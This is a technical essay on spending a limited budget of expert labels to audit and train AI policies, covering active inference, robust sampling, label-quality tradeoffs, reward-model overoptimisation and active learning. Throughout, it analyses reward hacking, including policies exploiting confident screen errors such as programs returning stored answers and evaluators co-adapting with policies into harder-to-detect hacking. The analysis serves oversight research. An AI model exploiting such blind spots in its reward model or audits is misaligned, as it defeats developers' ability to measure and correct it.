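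In practice nobody knows the screen's error rate for each output. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the label is 1. For a well-calibrated classifier this is twice the error rate, not its square root, so by the same algebra as before, auditing in proportion to it is no more precise than auditing uniformly. They recommend mixing the rule with uniform sampling so that no audit probability gets too small. Mixing also improves precision here, since a half-and-half mixture would give the developer's two groups 182 and 118 labels, with a standard error of 0.77 points against a best possible 0.76.

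Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey from after the 2020 US presidential election. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging, they needed over 85% fewer labels than a plain random sample and about 25% fewer than uniform sampling combined with the same predictions. That combination, called prediction-powered inference, is the special case in which every a_i is equal. For the relationship between age and income in census data, the same two reductions were around 80% and over 60%. Much of the gain therefore comes from using the predictions at all, and choosing which items to label adds an amount that varies a lot. The developer's case looks similar. If half of the outputs are correct, 300 random expert labels on their own give a standard error of 2.9 points. Adding the screen's verdicts lowers it to 0.97, and also choosing the audits well lowers it to 0.76.

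The proofs assume that all items are independent draws from one distribution. In a sequential version, the predictive model and the audit rule can change as labels come in, but the items must still come from the same distribution. A policy in training violates this assumption from one round to the next. The estimate for each round's outputs is still unbiased, whatever produced them, because the developer sets the audit probabilities in that round. But the developer can no longer pool labels from different rounds as if they described the same outputs, and cannot be sure that audit probabilities based on last round's errors are still good ones.

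### Confident mistakes and robust sampling

An unbiased estimate can still vary too much to be useful. Suppose ten accepted errors look so safe, judging by the screen's confidence score, that each has a 0.1% chance of being audited. In 99 rounds out of 100, the experts read none of them, and the estimated error rate is 0.1 points too low. In the remaining round they catch one, the formula counts it as 1,000 errors, and the estimate jumps by 10 points. The estimate is right on average, but these ten outputs alone add more variance than an estimate from a simple random sample of 300 has in total.

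Zrnic and Candès saw a milder form of this when they trained the predictive model on only ten examples. Sampling by its uncertainty was then worse than sampling uniformly, until they let the model update after every 100 new responses. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, look for a rule that protects against such scores without discarding good ones. Their method has four steps:

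1. Experts label an initial batch, which counts towards the budget, and the developer uses it to estimate how large the screen's squared error is for different kinds of item.
2. The developer defines a range of rules between the score-based rule a and the uniform rule u, all with the same expected number of labels. In the version they recommend, the audit probability is proportional to a^(1−ρ) × u^ρ, where ρ = 0 is the score-based rule and ρ = 1 the uniform one.
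3. For each ρ, the developer calculates the average of the estimated squared error divided by the audit probability, which is the part of the variance that the rule controls.
4. Because the error estimates may themselves be wrong, the developer chooses the ρ that does best in the worst case, over all errors in those estimates up to a certain total size.

If the estimate of the best ρ converges to the true value, the variance in large samples is no higher than that of either the score-based or the uniform rule. For yes-or-no labels, setting ρ = 0.5 in the geometric form in step 2, halfway between the two rules, makes the audit probability proportional to the square root of the original one, so a score that tracks the error rate produces the best possible rule. That may help explain why this form did better than two alternatives on the election survey.

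When the predictive model for the same survey was trained on little data, score-based sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, and the robust rule was more precise than both. Li, Zrnic and Candès also used GPT-4o's ratings of its confidence in its own labels for political bias, politeness and misinformation. These ratings are often too high, which makes some audit probabilities tiny, and sampling directly by them frequently produced wide confidence intervals. The robust rule was essentially never worse than uniform sampling. However, it is sensitive to the size of error the developer allows for in step 4, which must be chosen using existing data. The initial batch must also resemble the items that follow. If a developer estimated the screen's errors in round one and used that estimate in round ten, the robust rule would protect against noise in the estimate, but not necessarily against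 a change in where the errors occur.

### When the confident verdicts get worse

Now suppose the error rate among confident outputs rises from 1% to 10%, as it might if training had rewarded a kind of error that the screen accepts with confidence. The unsure outputs are unchanged. There are now 900 errors among the confident outputs and 200 among the unsure ones, and the overall error rate has risen from 2.9% to 11%.

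A developer who sends only unsure outputs to the experts sees none of this. With 300 labels, the error rate among the unsure outputs would be about 20% both before and after the change, and more labels under the same rule would not help. Under the Neyman split, the 207 confident outputs that the experts read would contain about 21 errors instead of the expected two, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

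The table gives the standard error of the estimated error rate, in percentage points, before and after the change.

| Split of the 300 labels | Confident / unsure | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random over all outputs | about 270 / 30 | 0.97 | 1.81 |
| Neyman, for the old error rates | 207 / 93 | 0.75 | 1.92 |
| In proportion to errors expected under the old rates | 93 / 207 | 0.97 | 2.81 |
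| Neyman, for the new error rates | 261 / 39 | 0.85 | 1.79 |
| Unsure outputs only | 0 / 300 | none | none |

After the change, the split that was best for the old error rates is slightly worse than random sampling. Updating it helps little, because the new optimum improves on random sampling by only 0.02 points. Targeting works by exploiting a difference between groups, and that difference has shrunk from twentyfold to twofold. Keeping an outdated Neyman split does little harm because it always left most of the labels in the large group, but the results of the rule that follows expected errors worsen much more.

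### How many outputs to screen

So far the number of outputs has been fixed at 10,000. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, treat it as part of the choice. Each screen verdict costs c_s, each expert label costs c_e, and the outputs themselves are free and unlimited. If every output has the same audit probability a, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

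a = √( (c_s / c_e) × M / (V − M) )

where M is the mean squared difference between the screen's verdict and the expert's, and V is the variance of the expert's verdicts. If M is at least V × c_e/(c_e + c_s), the screen is not worth using and the whole budget should go to experts.

The developer's screen costs 1/2,000 as much as expert review. With M = 0.029 and half of the outputs correct, so that V = 0.25, the best audit probability is 0.8%. The $6,100 would then pay for screening about 35,000 outputs and reviewing 287 of them, which gives a standard error of 1.04 points for the policy's true rate of correct outputs. Screening 10,000 and reviewing 300 gives 1.09 points, and spending everything on experts gives 2.9. At these prices, using the screen greatly reduces the error, but the exact ratio of screening to review makes little difference.

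The screen's value also depends on the policy. If training raised the share of correct outputs to 97%, V would fall to 0.0291, barely above M. A screen that still misjudged 2.9% of outputs would then accept nearly all of them, and its verdicts would carry almost no information.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the best rule when the audit probability can vary. As in active inference, the probability rises with the square root of the expected squared error, but above a threshold the experts read every item. One test estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. The cheap rater was a small fine-tuned model and the expensive one was a majority of ten verdicts from a larger model, so no people were involved. The varying rule reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed.

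That result relied on settings learnt from comparisons between other models, which is reasonable when the screen makes similar mistakes on the new model and the old ones. Where no such data existed, Angelopoulos and colleagues had the expensive rater label all of the first 200 items, which would use up two thirds of the invented developer's labels for a round. A constant audit probability helped throughout, and on two of their datasets varying it was only slightly better, because the estimated uncertainty did not vary much and was often wrong. The benefit of a constant rate is probably the more useful finding for a policy in training, since the developer can set that rate from one average, re-estimated each round, without having to estimate where the screen fails.

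Other work extends the approach to more sources of verdicts. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) covers several AI judges with known prices, whose consistency varies by question and has to be learnt as verdicts come in. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) combines expert labels with cheaper crowd labels. The combined estimates are less biased than those from the crowd alone and less variable than those from the experts alone, and Meta uses the method to measure models in production. Both papers estimate the performance of a model that does not change while the labels are collected.

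### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

When labels are used to train a classifier or reward model rather than to estimate an average, the model needs enough examples to learn the task, and enough of them must be correct. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this tradeoff directly in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, which they reported little public research had done. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a weak label $0.10. The weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on correct ones, to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks.

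The best split depended on the budget, and Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes:

- Up to $64, all the money should go on weak labels. The budget buys too few correct labels to teach the model much, and even the weak ones are not yet plentiful enough for it to stop improving.
- From $256 to just under $1,024, a mixture is best. The model learns what it can from many weak labels, after which a further dollar does more good if it buys correct ones.
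- From $1,024 upwards, all the money should go on correct labels, because there are enough of them to train the model almost to its limit.

The last boundary is less sharp than it sounds, because in their results the best mix for a budget of $1,025 still had 30% weak labels. These labels are so cheap that they made up only about 4% of the spending. At $257, the best mix had 90% weak labels, which made up roughly half of the spending. Average accuracy rose from 70% at $65 to 77% at $257, 82% at $1,025 and 87% at $4,097.

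Which examples got correct labels mattered less than the size of the budget. Choosing the examples with the least confident predictions after the model's weak training raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 and had no effect at $1,025. Putting two examples in the prompt, which draws out the model's existing ability at the task, raised accuracy by up to 5 points. Larger models also needed fewer correct labels. Training on 256 or 1,024 of them brought out most of Llama-3 70B's ability to answer a set of exam questions, but did not reliably do the same for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about the minimum number of examples OpenAI's service accepted.

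The invented developer's budget, equivalent to 300 expert labels, falls in the mixed regime, though the boundary would probably be lower for a large model. A more serious problem is that Mallen and Belrose draw all their examples from a fixed pool, and the weak labeller makes the same kinds of mistake throughout. A reward model trained on a mixture of weak and expert labels would learn many of the weak labeller's mistakes, and would then be used to score outputs from a policy that was learning to get high scores from it.

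In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) allow for only one change of data source. They trained small classifiers to detect hate speech in one dataset and then adapted them to another, using labels from the language model LLaMA-3 8B, from people, or from both. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. The average was 0.672 without adaptation. Training on the classifier's own confident predictions lowered it to 0.647, whereas training on LLaMA's confident labels raised it to 0.861. When they added up to 2,000 human labels, the best combinations reached 0.914, which is slightly too high because they picked the best combination for each pair of datasets by its test score.

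No combination beat the best result without human labels until it included between 200 and 800 of them. Human labels without LLaMA's usually failed to beat that result even at 2,000. Whether posts were selected by uncertainty, by disagreement between the two models or at random mattered less than whether LLaMA's labels were included. This fits what Mallen and Belrose found about uncertainty, and it suggests that a developer with a few hundred labels and a fairly good screen should settle the mix of labels before the selection rule. But that advice comes from pools of posts that do not change in response to the labels. When posts do change, the selection rule also determines which mistakes keep earning a reward.

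### Guaranteeing the quality of a labelled dataset

A developer could also aim to get nearly every label in a dataset right with as few expert labels as possible. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) offers a method with a guarantee on the error rate. The user sets a tolerable error rate, such as 5%, and a tolerable chance of exceeding it. Experts label a random sample, which the method uses to calculate an upper bound on the error rate for each possible uncertainty threshold, assuming experts label every item above the threshold and the AI model labels the rest. Experts then label all items above the highest threshold whose upper bound is within the tolerable error rate.

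With a 5% limit on errors, this method saved between 14% and 60% of expert labels on text and image datasets and stayed just within the limit. A fixed rule, such as sending experts every item with a stated uncertainty of 10% or more, was less reliable. When the task was to label whether news articles agreed that global warming is a serious concern, the fixed rule saved 63% of expert labels but left 10% of the labels wrong. Combining two AI models saved more expert labels than using either alone. For labels of political bias in news articles, GPT-4o alone saved 14% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, while a learnt rule for choosing between them saved 42%.

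The guarantee holds however poor the uncertainty scores are, but poor scores waste labels. In the worst case Candès and colleagues describe, the model is wrong whenever it is confident and right whenever it is unsure, so the method collects expert labels for every item the model had already labeled correctly. The guarantee needs no assumption about where the data came from, because it treats the dataset as fixed and considers only the randomness in the procedure. For the same reason, it applies only to that dataset, and the developer would have to repeat the procedure on each round's outputs.

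Even in the best of these cases, experts labelled 40% of the items, compared with the 3% that the invented developer can afford. By construction, nearly all the remaining errors lie below the threshold, among the items where the AI model is most confident. Their location doesn't change the 5% error rate of a fixed dataset, but if the labels were used as rewards, the errors would form a systematic pattern of the kind that policies learnt to exploit in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

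*HyPAC* (2026) extends the idea to a chain of labellers, from cheap models through stronger ones to people, and minimises the total cost for a given error limit. *ACT as Human* (2025) offers a rule of thumb for the human share, which is to buy as many human labels as the AI labeller makes errors, plus a buffer because the AI critic that looks for mistakes will miss some. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap to training on fully human labels in four of six datasets. In the first example, the developer's 300 labels cover the screen's 290 errors and leave only 10 for a buffer. If the confident verdicts get worse and errors rise to 1,100, the same rule would require nearly four times the budget.

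### Different kinds of expert label

An expert can write out the correct answer or, for less money, only say which of two AI answers is closer to it. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to divide a budget between these two kinds of label when the aim is to estimate some property of the data. Without some correct answers, the estimate does not converge on the right value, however many comparisons the developer buys. Comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price, which the method calculates from an initial set of fully labelled items.

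Dong and colleagues assume that labels are missing at random, meaning that the chance of labelling an item depends only on what is visible beforehand (its content and the two AI answers) and not on the hidden truth. Audits with recorded probabilities satisfy this by design. Letting reviewers pick whatever looks wrong to them would probably violate it. The items must also come from one fixed distribution, as in active inference.

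A developer may also have to choose between detailed verdicts and summaries. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) compares fine labels, which give K separate scores, with coarse labels, which give only a weighted sum of those scores. Let λ be the information a dollar of coarse labels provides about that sum, divided by the information a dollar of fine labels provides about it. The best fixed design includes some coarse labels exactly when λ > K. Providing more information per dollar about the sum (λ > 1) is not enough, because each dollar spent on coarse labels also takes fine labels away from the K − 1 other things the developer needs to learn.

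Suppose a $20 review rates a program on correctness, security, speed and readability, and a quick overall score estimates the average of the four, with as much noise as each separate rating. Averaging the four ratings removes three quarters of the noise variance, so the review (the fine label) is four times as informative about the average as the quick score (the coarse label). For λ to exceed 4, the quick score must therefore cost less than a sixteenth as much as the review, or $1.25.

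Developers also divide annotation between stages of training. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines the split between supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates good answers, and the reinforcement learning that follows. A wide range of splits came within 2–10% of the best one found. The range was wider for larger models, and a range found with a small model carried over to a large one. The policy did change during these experiments, because they include on-policy reinforcement learning. But they varied how much annotation each stage gets, not which outputs within a stage get it, so they don't show that many ways of choosing outputs would also come close to the best.

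HyPER, a method Miranda and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to the developer's problem. It decides which pairs of outputs humans should compare and which an AI should, by predicting how good a reward model each possible mix would produce. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that the experiments test the reward models themselves and their use in picking the best of several finished answers. The model that writes the answers stays fixed in both tests, and it is still unknown whether the same mix would be best for training a policy with DPO or reinforcement learning.

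## When to buy expert labels as outputs drift

The hypothetical developer can afford 3,000 expert labels over ten rounds of training. It could buy 300 each round, use all 3,000 on the starting policy's outputs, or buy a large first batch and smaller ones later. To separate the effect of when labels are bought from the effect of which outputs are labeled, assume that the experts always review a random sample of the policy's current outputs.

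A developer can choose when to buy an expert label only if the label is useful beyond the output it describes. If a verdict only replaces one program's reward, the developer has to buy it in the round that produces the program. A verdict used to train a reward model stays useful longer, because the reward model scores outputs in every later round. How long it stays useful depends on how far those outputs drift from the ones the experts saw.

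### Why a reward model goes stale

Suppose a program's true quality is its length minus length²/400, so it rises up to 200 lines and then falls. The reward model can only learn a straight line. The starting policy writes programs of 50 to 150 lines, where quality rises with length, so the line slopes upwards and its scores are nearly right. Training then favours longer programs. At 300 lines the reward model predicts a quality of about 173, but the true quality is 75, lower than at 150 lines. Labelling another million short programs would only make the estimate of the slope more precise.

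Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general argument:

1. As the number of labels on the starting policy's outputs grows, the fitted reward model approaches the parameters θ° that have the lowest average loss on those outputs.
2. After some updates the policy writes different outputs. The best parameters for scoring those, θ*, are the ones with the lowest average loss on the new outputs.
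3. On the new outputs, the loss of θ° is therefore at least as large as the loss of θ*. The two are typically equal only before the first update.
4. The optimiser keeps using θ°, so it generally moves the policy towards the wrong optimum, however many labels the developer bought at the start.

This argument needs a reward model that cannot represent the experts' judgement exactly, like the straight line. A perfectly flexible model with unlimited labels would escape it. Real budgets add a second problem, which is that outputs the starting policy almost never writes get almost no labels. (A lie detector trained on another model's outputs can go stale for the same reasons.)

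Optimisation also makes rare errors common. A reward model might score 99.9% of outputs correctly but give the other 0.1% higher scores than any good output. If the policy writes 1,000 outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping an error is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Reinforcement learning makes these errors more common gradually. The average error rate on the starting outputs is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because optimisation favours the outputs that the reward model overrates.

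### The overoptimisation law of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the experts and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of outputs that it had labelled. As they optimised against these smaller models, the true reward rose and then fell.

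They described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Best-of-n means writing n outputs and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and data. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial rather than deriving them. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

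The table uses invented constants: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 64 | out of reach | 1.47 |
| 16 | 256 | out of reach | 0.73 |
| 20 | 400 | out of reach | 0.02 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 150 outputs per prompt. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 7.4, and by d = 20 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to ordinary noise in the scores, which makes the gain smaller than the reward model predicts but never reverses it. They attribute β mostly to outputs unlike the labelled ones, as with the 300-line programs. Fresh labels on current outputs should therefore reduce β but not the noise.

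More labels raised true reward and delayed its fall, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot, while training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what retraining in rounds should achieve. If training covers the distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula applies k times to a distance of d/k, and the total rises by

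β × d × log k

In the table's example, a single round to d = 8 gives 1.47, while four rounds of d = 2 give 4 × 0.92 = 3.69. This advantage for spreading labels out assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. A reward model as good as the first needs about as many labels as the first, so four rounds would need about four times as many labels. If the developer split 3,000 labels into ten batches and trained each reward model on its own batch alone, each would have only 300 labels, well below the threshold of 2,000.

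Later work supports the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of true reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

The effect of the number of labels was less tidy in 2022, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for it. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

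√( min(log M, K) )

They derive the formula from a model in which each output's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. To test it, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the expert and had it label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all on outputs from the starting policy. The formula fit the peak true reward very well, although a plain log M fit about equally well for the smallest reward model.

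Returns on additional labels diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 labels to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter and cost the invented developer $5.9 million. The KL limit should also grow only with log M, so doubling the labels justifies about 0.7 more units of KL. These results apply to a single purchase at the start. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when the developer collects labels as the policy changes. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of finished outputs, not a policy in training.

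### Buying everything at the start

The cleanest comparison of label timing is still *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which simulated robots and Atari agents learnt from comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. In one variant, "no online queries", all the comparisons were collected at the beginning of training instead of throughout. For this test, a program that knew the real score did the labelling. The robots got 700 labels under either schedule, and the Atari agents got 5,000 at the start or about 5,500 spread over the run.

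Buying all the labels at the start gave poor results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learnt to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the situations the agent encountered changed as it learnt.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to language models. The early clips came from an untrained network acting at random, so they had little in common with competent play. A language model that already follows instructions starts much closer to its final behaviour, so its first outputs should be more useful as examples.

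Their usual schedule was a compromise. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels were for the untrained network's behaviour, to give the reward model a decent start, and the labelling rate then fell as training went on. On Atari, 500 labels came first, and the rate was then roughly proportional to 5 million/(T + 5 million), where T is the number of frames played. Over a run of 50 million frames, that puts half of the remaining labels in about the first quarter of training. The Atari reward model also trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence. Where experts only correct errors, spending can taper without a schedule, because fewer errors are left.

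### Retraining in rounds

Language-model developers usually buy labels in batches. In the standard loop described in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), people compare outputs from the latest policy, and the developer adds their choices to the earlier ones and trains a reward model on the whole collection to guide the next round. Anthropic and Meta have used versions of this loop to train Claude and Llama models.

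Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, varied what carries over from one round to the next. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a larger reward model stood in for human labelers and compared a pair of outputs for each of 1,000 instructions. After one round, true reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high KL however the labels were combined, though improvements shrank after the third round.

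Keeping all 4,000 labels worked best. Averaging the successive reward models, or their scores, was not clearly better than using the latest one, at least when the reward models were small. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, early overoptimisation did lasting damage, and average true reward did not get above zero in the third or fourth round.

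The four-round runs used four times as many labels as the single round, so the improvement could come from quantity rather than timing. One variant partly separates these effects by training its final reward model on only the latest 1,000 labels, the same number as in the first round. That model still performed much better at high KL, which is good evidence that fresh labels are more useful than early ones. The total budgets still differed, however, because 3,000 earlier labels had shaped the policy whose outputs received the last 1,000. Keeping the old labels improved results further, so they had lost only part of their value.

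Wolf and colleagues also connect the loop to performative prediction. The known guarantees that retraining will reach a stable reward model hold only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the outputs. Reinforcement learning can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy, so the developer cannot count on reaching a round after which no more labels are needed.

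In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained against a fixed reward model reached 58% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, then fell below 52% around step 120 as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With a reward model that kept updating alongside the policy, accuracy ended at 58.05%. Stopping the first run at its peak would have done nearly as well, but it is hard to know when to stop while the training reward is still rising.

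Smaller batches can also help for reasons unrelated to drift. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compared batches of 125 to 1,000 labels and got better reward models from the smaller ones, which let each retrained model influence the choice of the next pairs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matched the results of 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000 online ones, but it changed the choice of pairs, the training method and the timing together.

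### Getting more from old labels

A developer who has already spent the budget can still retrain. Ackermann and colleagues give more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight is

(current probability of output A × current probability of output B) / (the same product under the starting policy)

A few very large weights can dominate the fit, as with inverse-probability weighting. Weighting also can't help if the old data contains nothing like the current outputs.

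On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat the reference (the win rate) rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% after two such corrections, without any new labels. Reweighting probably accounts for only part of the gain. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely counted at most 1.4% more. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

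Other methods adapt the screen without buying expert labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adjusts the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled outputs, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) has a language model look for exploits during training and write rules that penalise them. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they settle into a form of hacking that is harder to detect. Expert labels on current outputs provide a check against this, which is one reason to keep some of the expert budget for later in training.

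### How many labels to hold back

The argument for buying labels early is that the first reward model affects all later training. A batch of 300 labels may be too small to train a useful one, although the threshold of 2,000 comes from 2022 models and Wolf and colleagues made progress with 1,000. Their finding that damaged policies rarely recover also supports buying early, but it depends on continuing from the damaged policy. A developer who keeps the original policy can label the failed policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and start again from the original, which uses computing time rather than labels.

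A strong KL penalty slows drift, so early labels stay relevant for longer, but the case for buying early is weaker than this suggests. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the true reward at a given KL. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty suppressed reward hacking mainly by preventing useful change, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that the penalty limits drift but does not repair a stale reward. Buying early with a strong penalty therefore suits a developer who wants only a small change in the policy.

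Some automated screens degrade little as the model trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked an AI judge over 100 training steps and 25,600 outputs, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. In *Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget* (2026), a predictor that decides where to spend sampling effort lost about six points of ranking accuracy (ROC-AUC) over 300 steps, with little effect on results. In such runs, expert labels saved for later would have been more useful at the start.

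These runs seem to differ from the failures in whether the early data already captured the true reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze a reward model after initial training and continued training the policy. Freezing did no harm where the model had captured the true reward, but true performance collapsed in an environment where it had not.

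None of these language-model experiments varies the timing of labels while holding their total number and the selection rule fixed. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) came close by moving an agent's goal halfway through training. But by then every method had used all but about one of its queries, so the experiment could not show which would have used later queries best. A version with a reserved budget is planned but has not been run.

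Until someone runs such a test, the invented developer could decide when to buy labels by checking the policy's own outputs. Having experts read 50 random accepted outputs in each of the ten rounds would use 500 of the 3,000 labels. If 5% of accepted outputs were errors, the experts would find two or three in a round, and if the share rose to 20%, they would find about ten. The developer could hold back perhaps a third of the other 2,500 labels and use the rest to train the first reward model. A stale reward model is hard to repair without new labels, but any labels left when training ends are wasted. If errors rose as in this example, the developer would use the reserve to label current outputs and retrain the reward model.

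## Choosing the outputs whose labels would teach the most

If experts label a random sample of outputs, many of their labels only confirm what the reward model already predicts. Active learning instead means labeling the examples that would probably improve a model the most. In RLHF that model is usually the reward model, so one well-chosen label can change the rewards for many outputs.

The more that learning a label would change the reward model's predictions, the more informative the label is. Correct outputs can also have informative labels, and a wrong output may earn no reward. Suppose the hypothetical developer trains four versions of a reward model on the same expert labels, each from a different random start. Each version estimates the chance that an expert would accept a program, and the program's reward is the average of the four estimates.

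| Program | Four estimates | Reward | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task with an unfamiliar algorithm | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.50 | accept |
| Follows one reading of an ambiguous task | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | depends on the expert |
| Crashes when it starts | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02 | reject |
| Returns stored answers | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.98 | reject |

Labeling the unfamiliar algorithm would teach the most, because the four versions of the reward model disagree about it and the label would show which of them are right. The reward model rates the crashing program as the most likely to be wrong, but labeling it would change almost nothing. The program with stored answers is the only wrong program that the reward model accepts, and the policy can exploit that error for nearly the full reward. All four versions give it a high probability of being good,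 so a rule that selects uncertain outputs skips it.

### Measuring doubt

Uncertainty sampling picks the examples whose predicted probability is closest to one half. When each example is a pair of outputs A and B, it picks the pairs with the smallest predicted difference, |r(x, A) − r(x, B)|. The rule ranks the first two programs in the table equally, because both average 0.5. But a label on the unfamiliar algorithm would resolve the uncertainty, while another label on the ambiguous task would mostly record one more expert's opinion.

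An epistemic neural network can separate the two cases. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that more data would remove. In the version that Asghari and colleagues use, a language model converts a prompt and an output into a list of numbers, and 100 small networks, called heads, each use that list to predict a reward. Every head is the sum of a random network that never changes and a second network that learns from the labels. The second network learns to compensate for the random one where labels are plentiful, so the heads' predictions agree there but still differ where labels are scarce. The extra heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

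Their rule for choosing pairs, which they call information-directed exploration, works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 outputs, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. For every pair, each of the 100 heads predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer the first output.
3. The labeller compares the pair for which these predictions have the highest variance.
4. After 64 such comparisons, the reward model, the heads and then the policy are ready for an update.

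One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Variance stands in for the information that a label should provide on average. In bits, that is

expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

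where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. In the developer's table, the unfamiliar algorithm scores 0.53 bits and the ambiguous task scores 0. The crashing program and the program with stored answers score about 0.002 bits each, so the rule treats a harmless failure and an accepted error alike.

An expert's rejection of the program with stored answers would teach the reward model a great deal, because the reward model gave that verdict a 2% chance. But the formula weights each possible verdict by the reward model's own probabilities, so the rejection adds little to the expected value. More heads might not help, because they share one language model and one set of labels. If neither distinguishes stored answers from ordinary short solutions, all the heads will probably make the same mistake. Asghari and colleagues list modelling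 uncertainty deeper inside the reward model as future work.

Training makes this blind spot worse. Suppose that 600 of the policy's 10,000 outputs return stored answers and the reward model is confident about all of them. If the developer chose 300 outputs by disagreement, experts would read none of the 600. A random 300 would include about 18, which might be enough to teach the reward model the pattern. Without such labels, outputs that return stored answers keep earning reward and become more common, and the reward model stays just as confident. The developer also cannot use inverse-probability weighting to estimate the number of missed errors, because always choosing the outputs with the most disagreement gives the others no chance of review.

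### A tenfold saving with simulated labels

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested rules of this kind without training the policy. A small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a rule chose two of them for comparison. The reward model trained on these comparisons was then tested on picking the best of 100 answers to each new prompt. The best rule matched the performance of 30,000 comparisons of random pairs with about a tenth as many comparisons.

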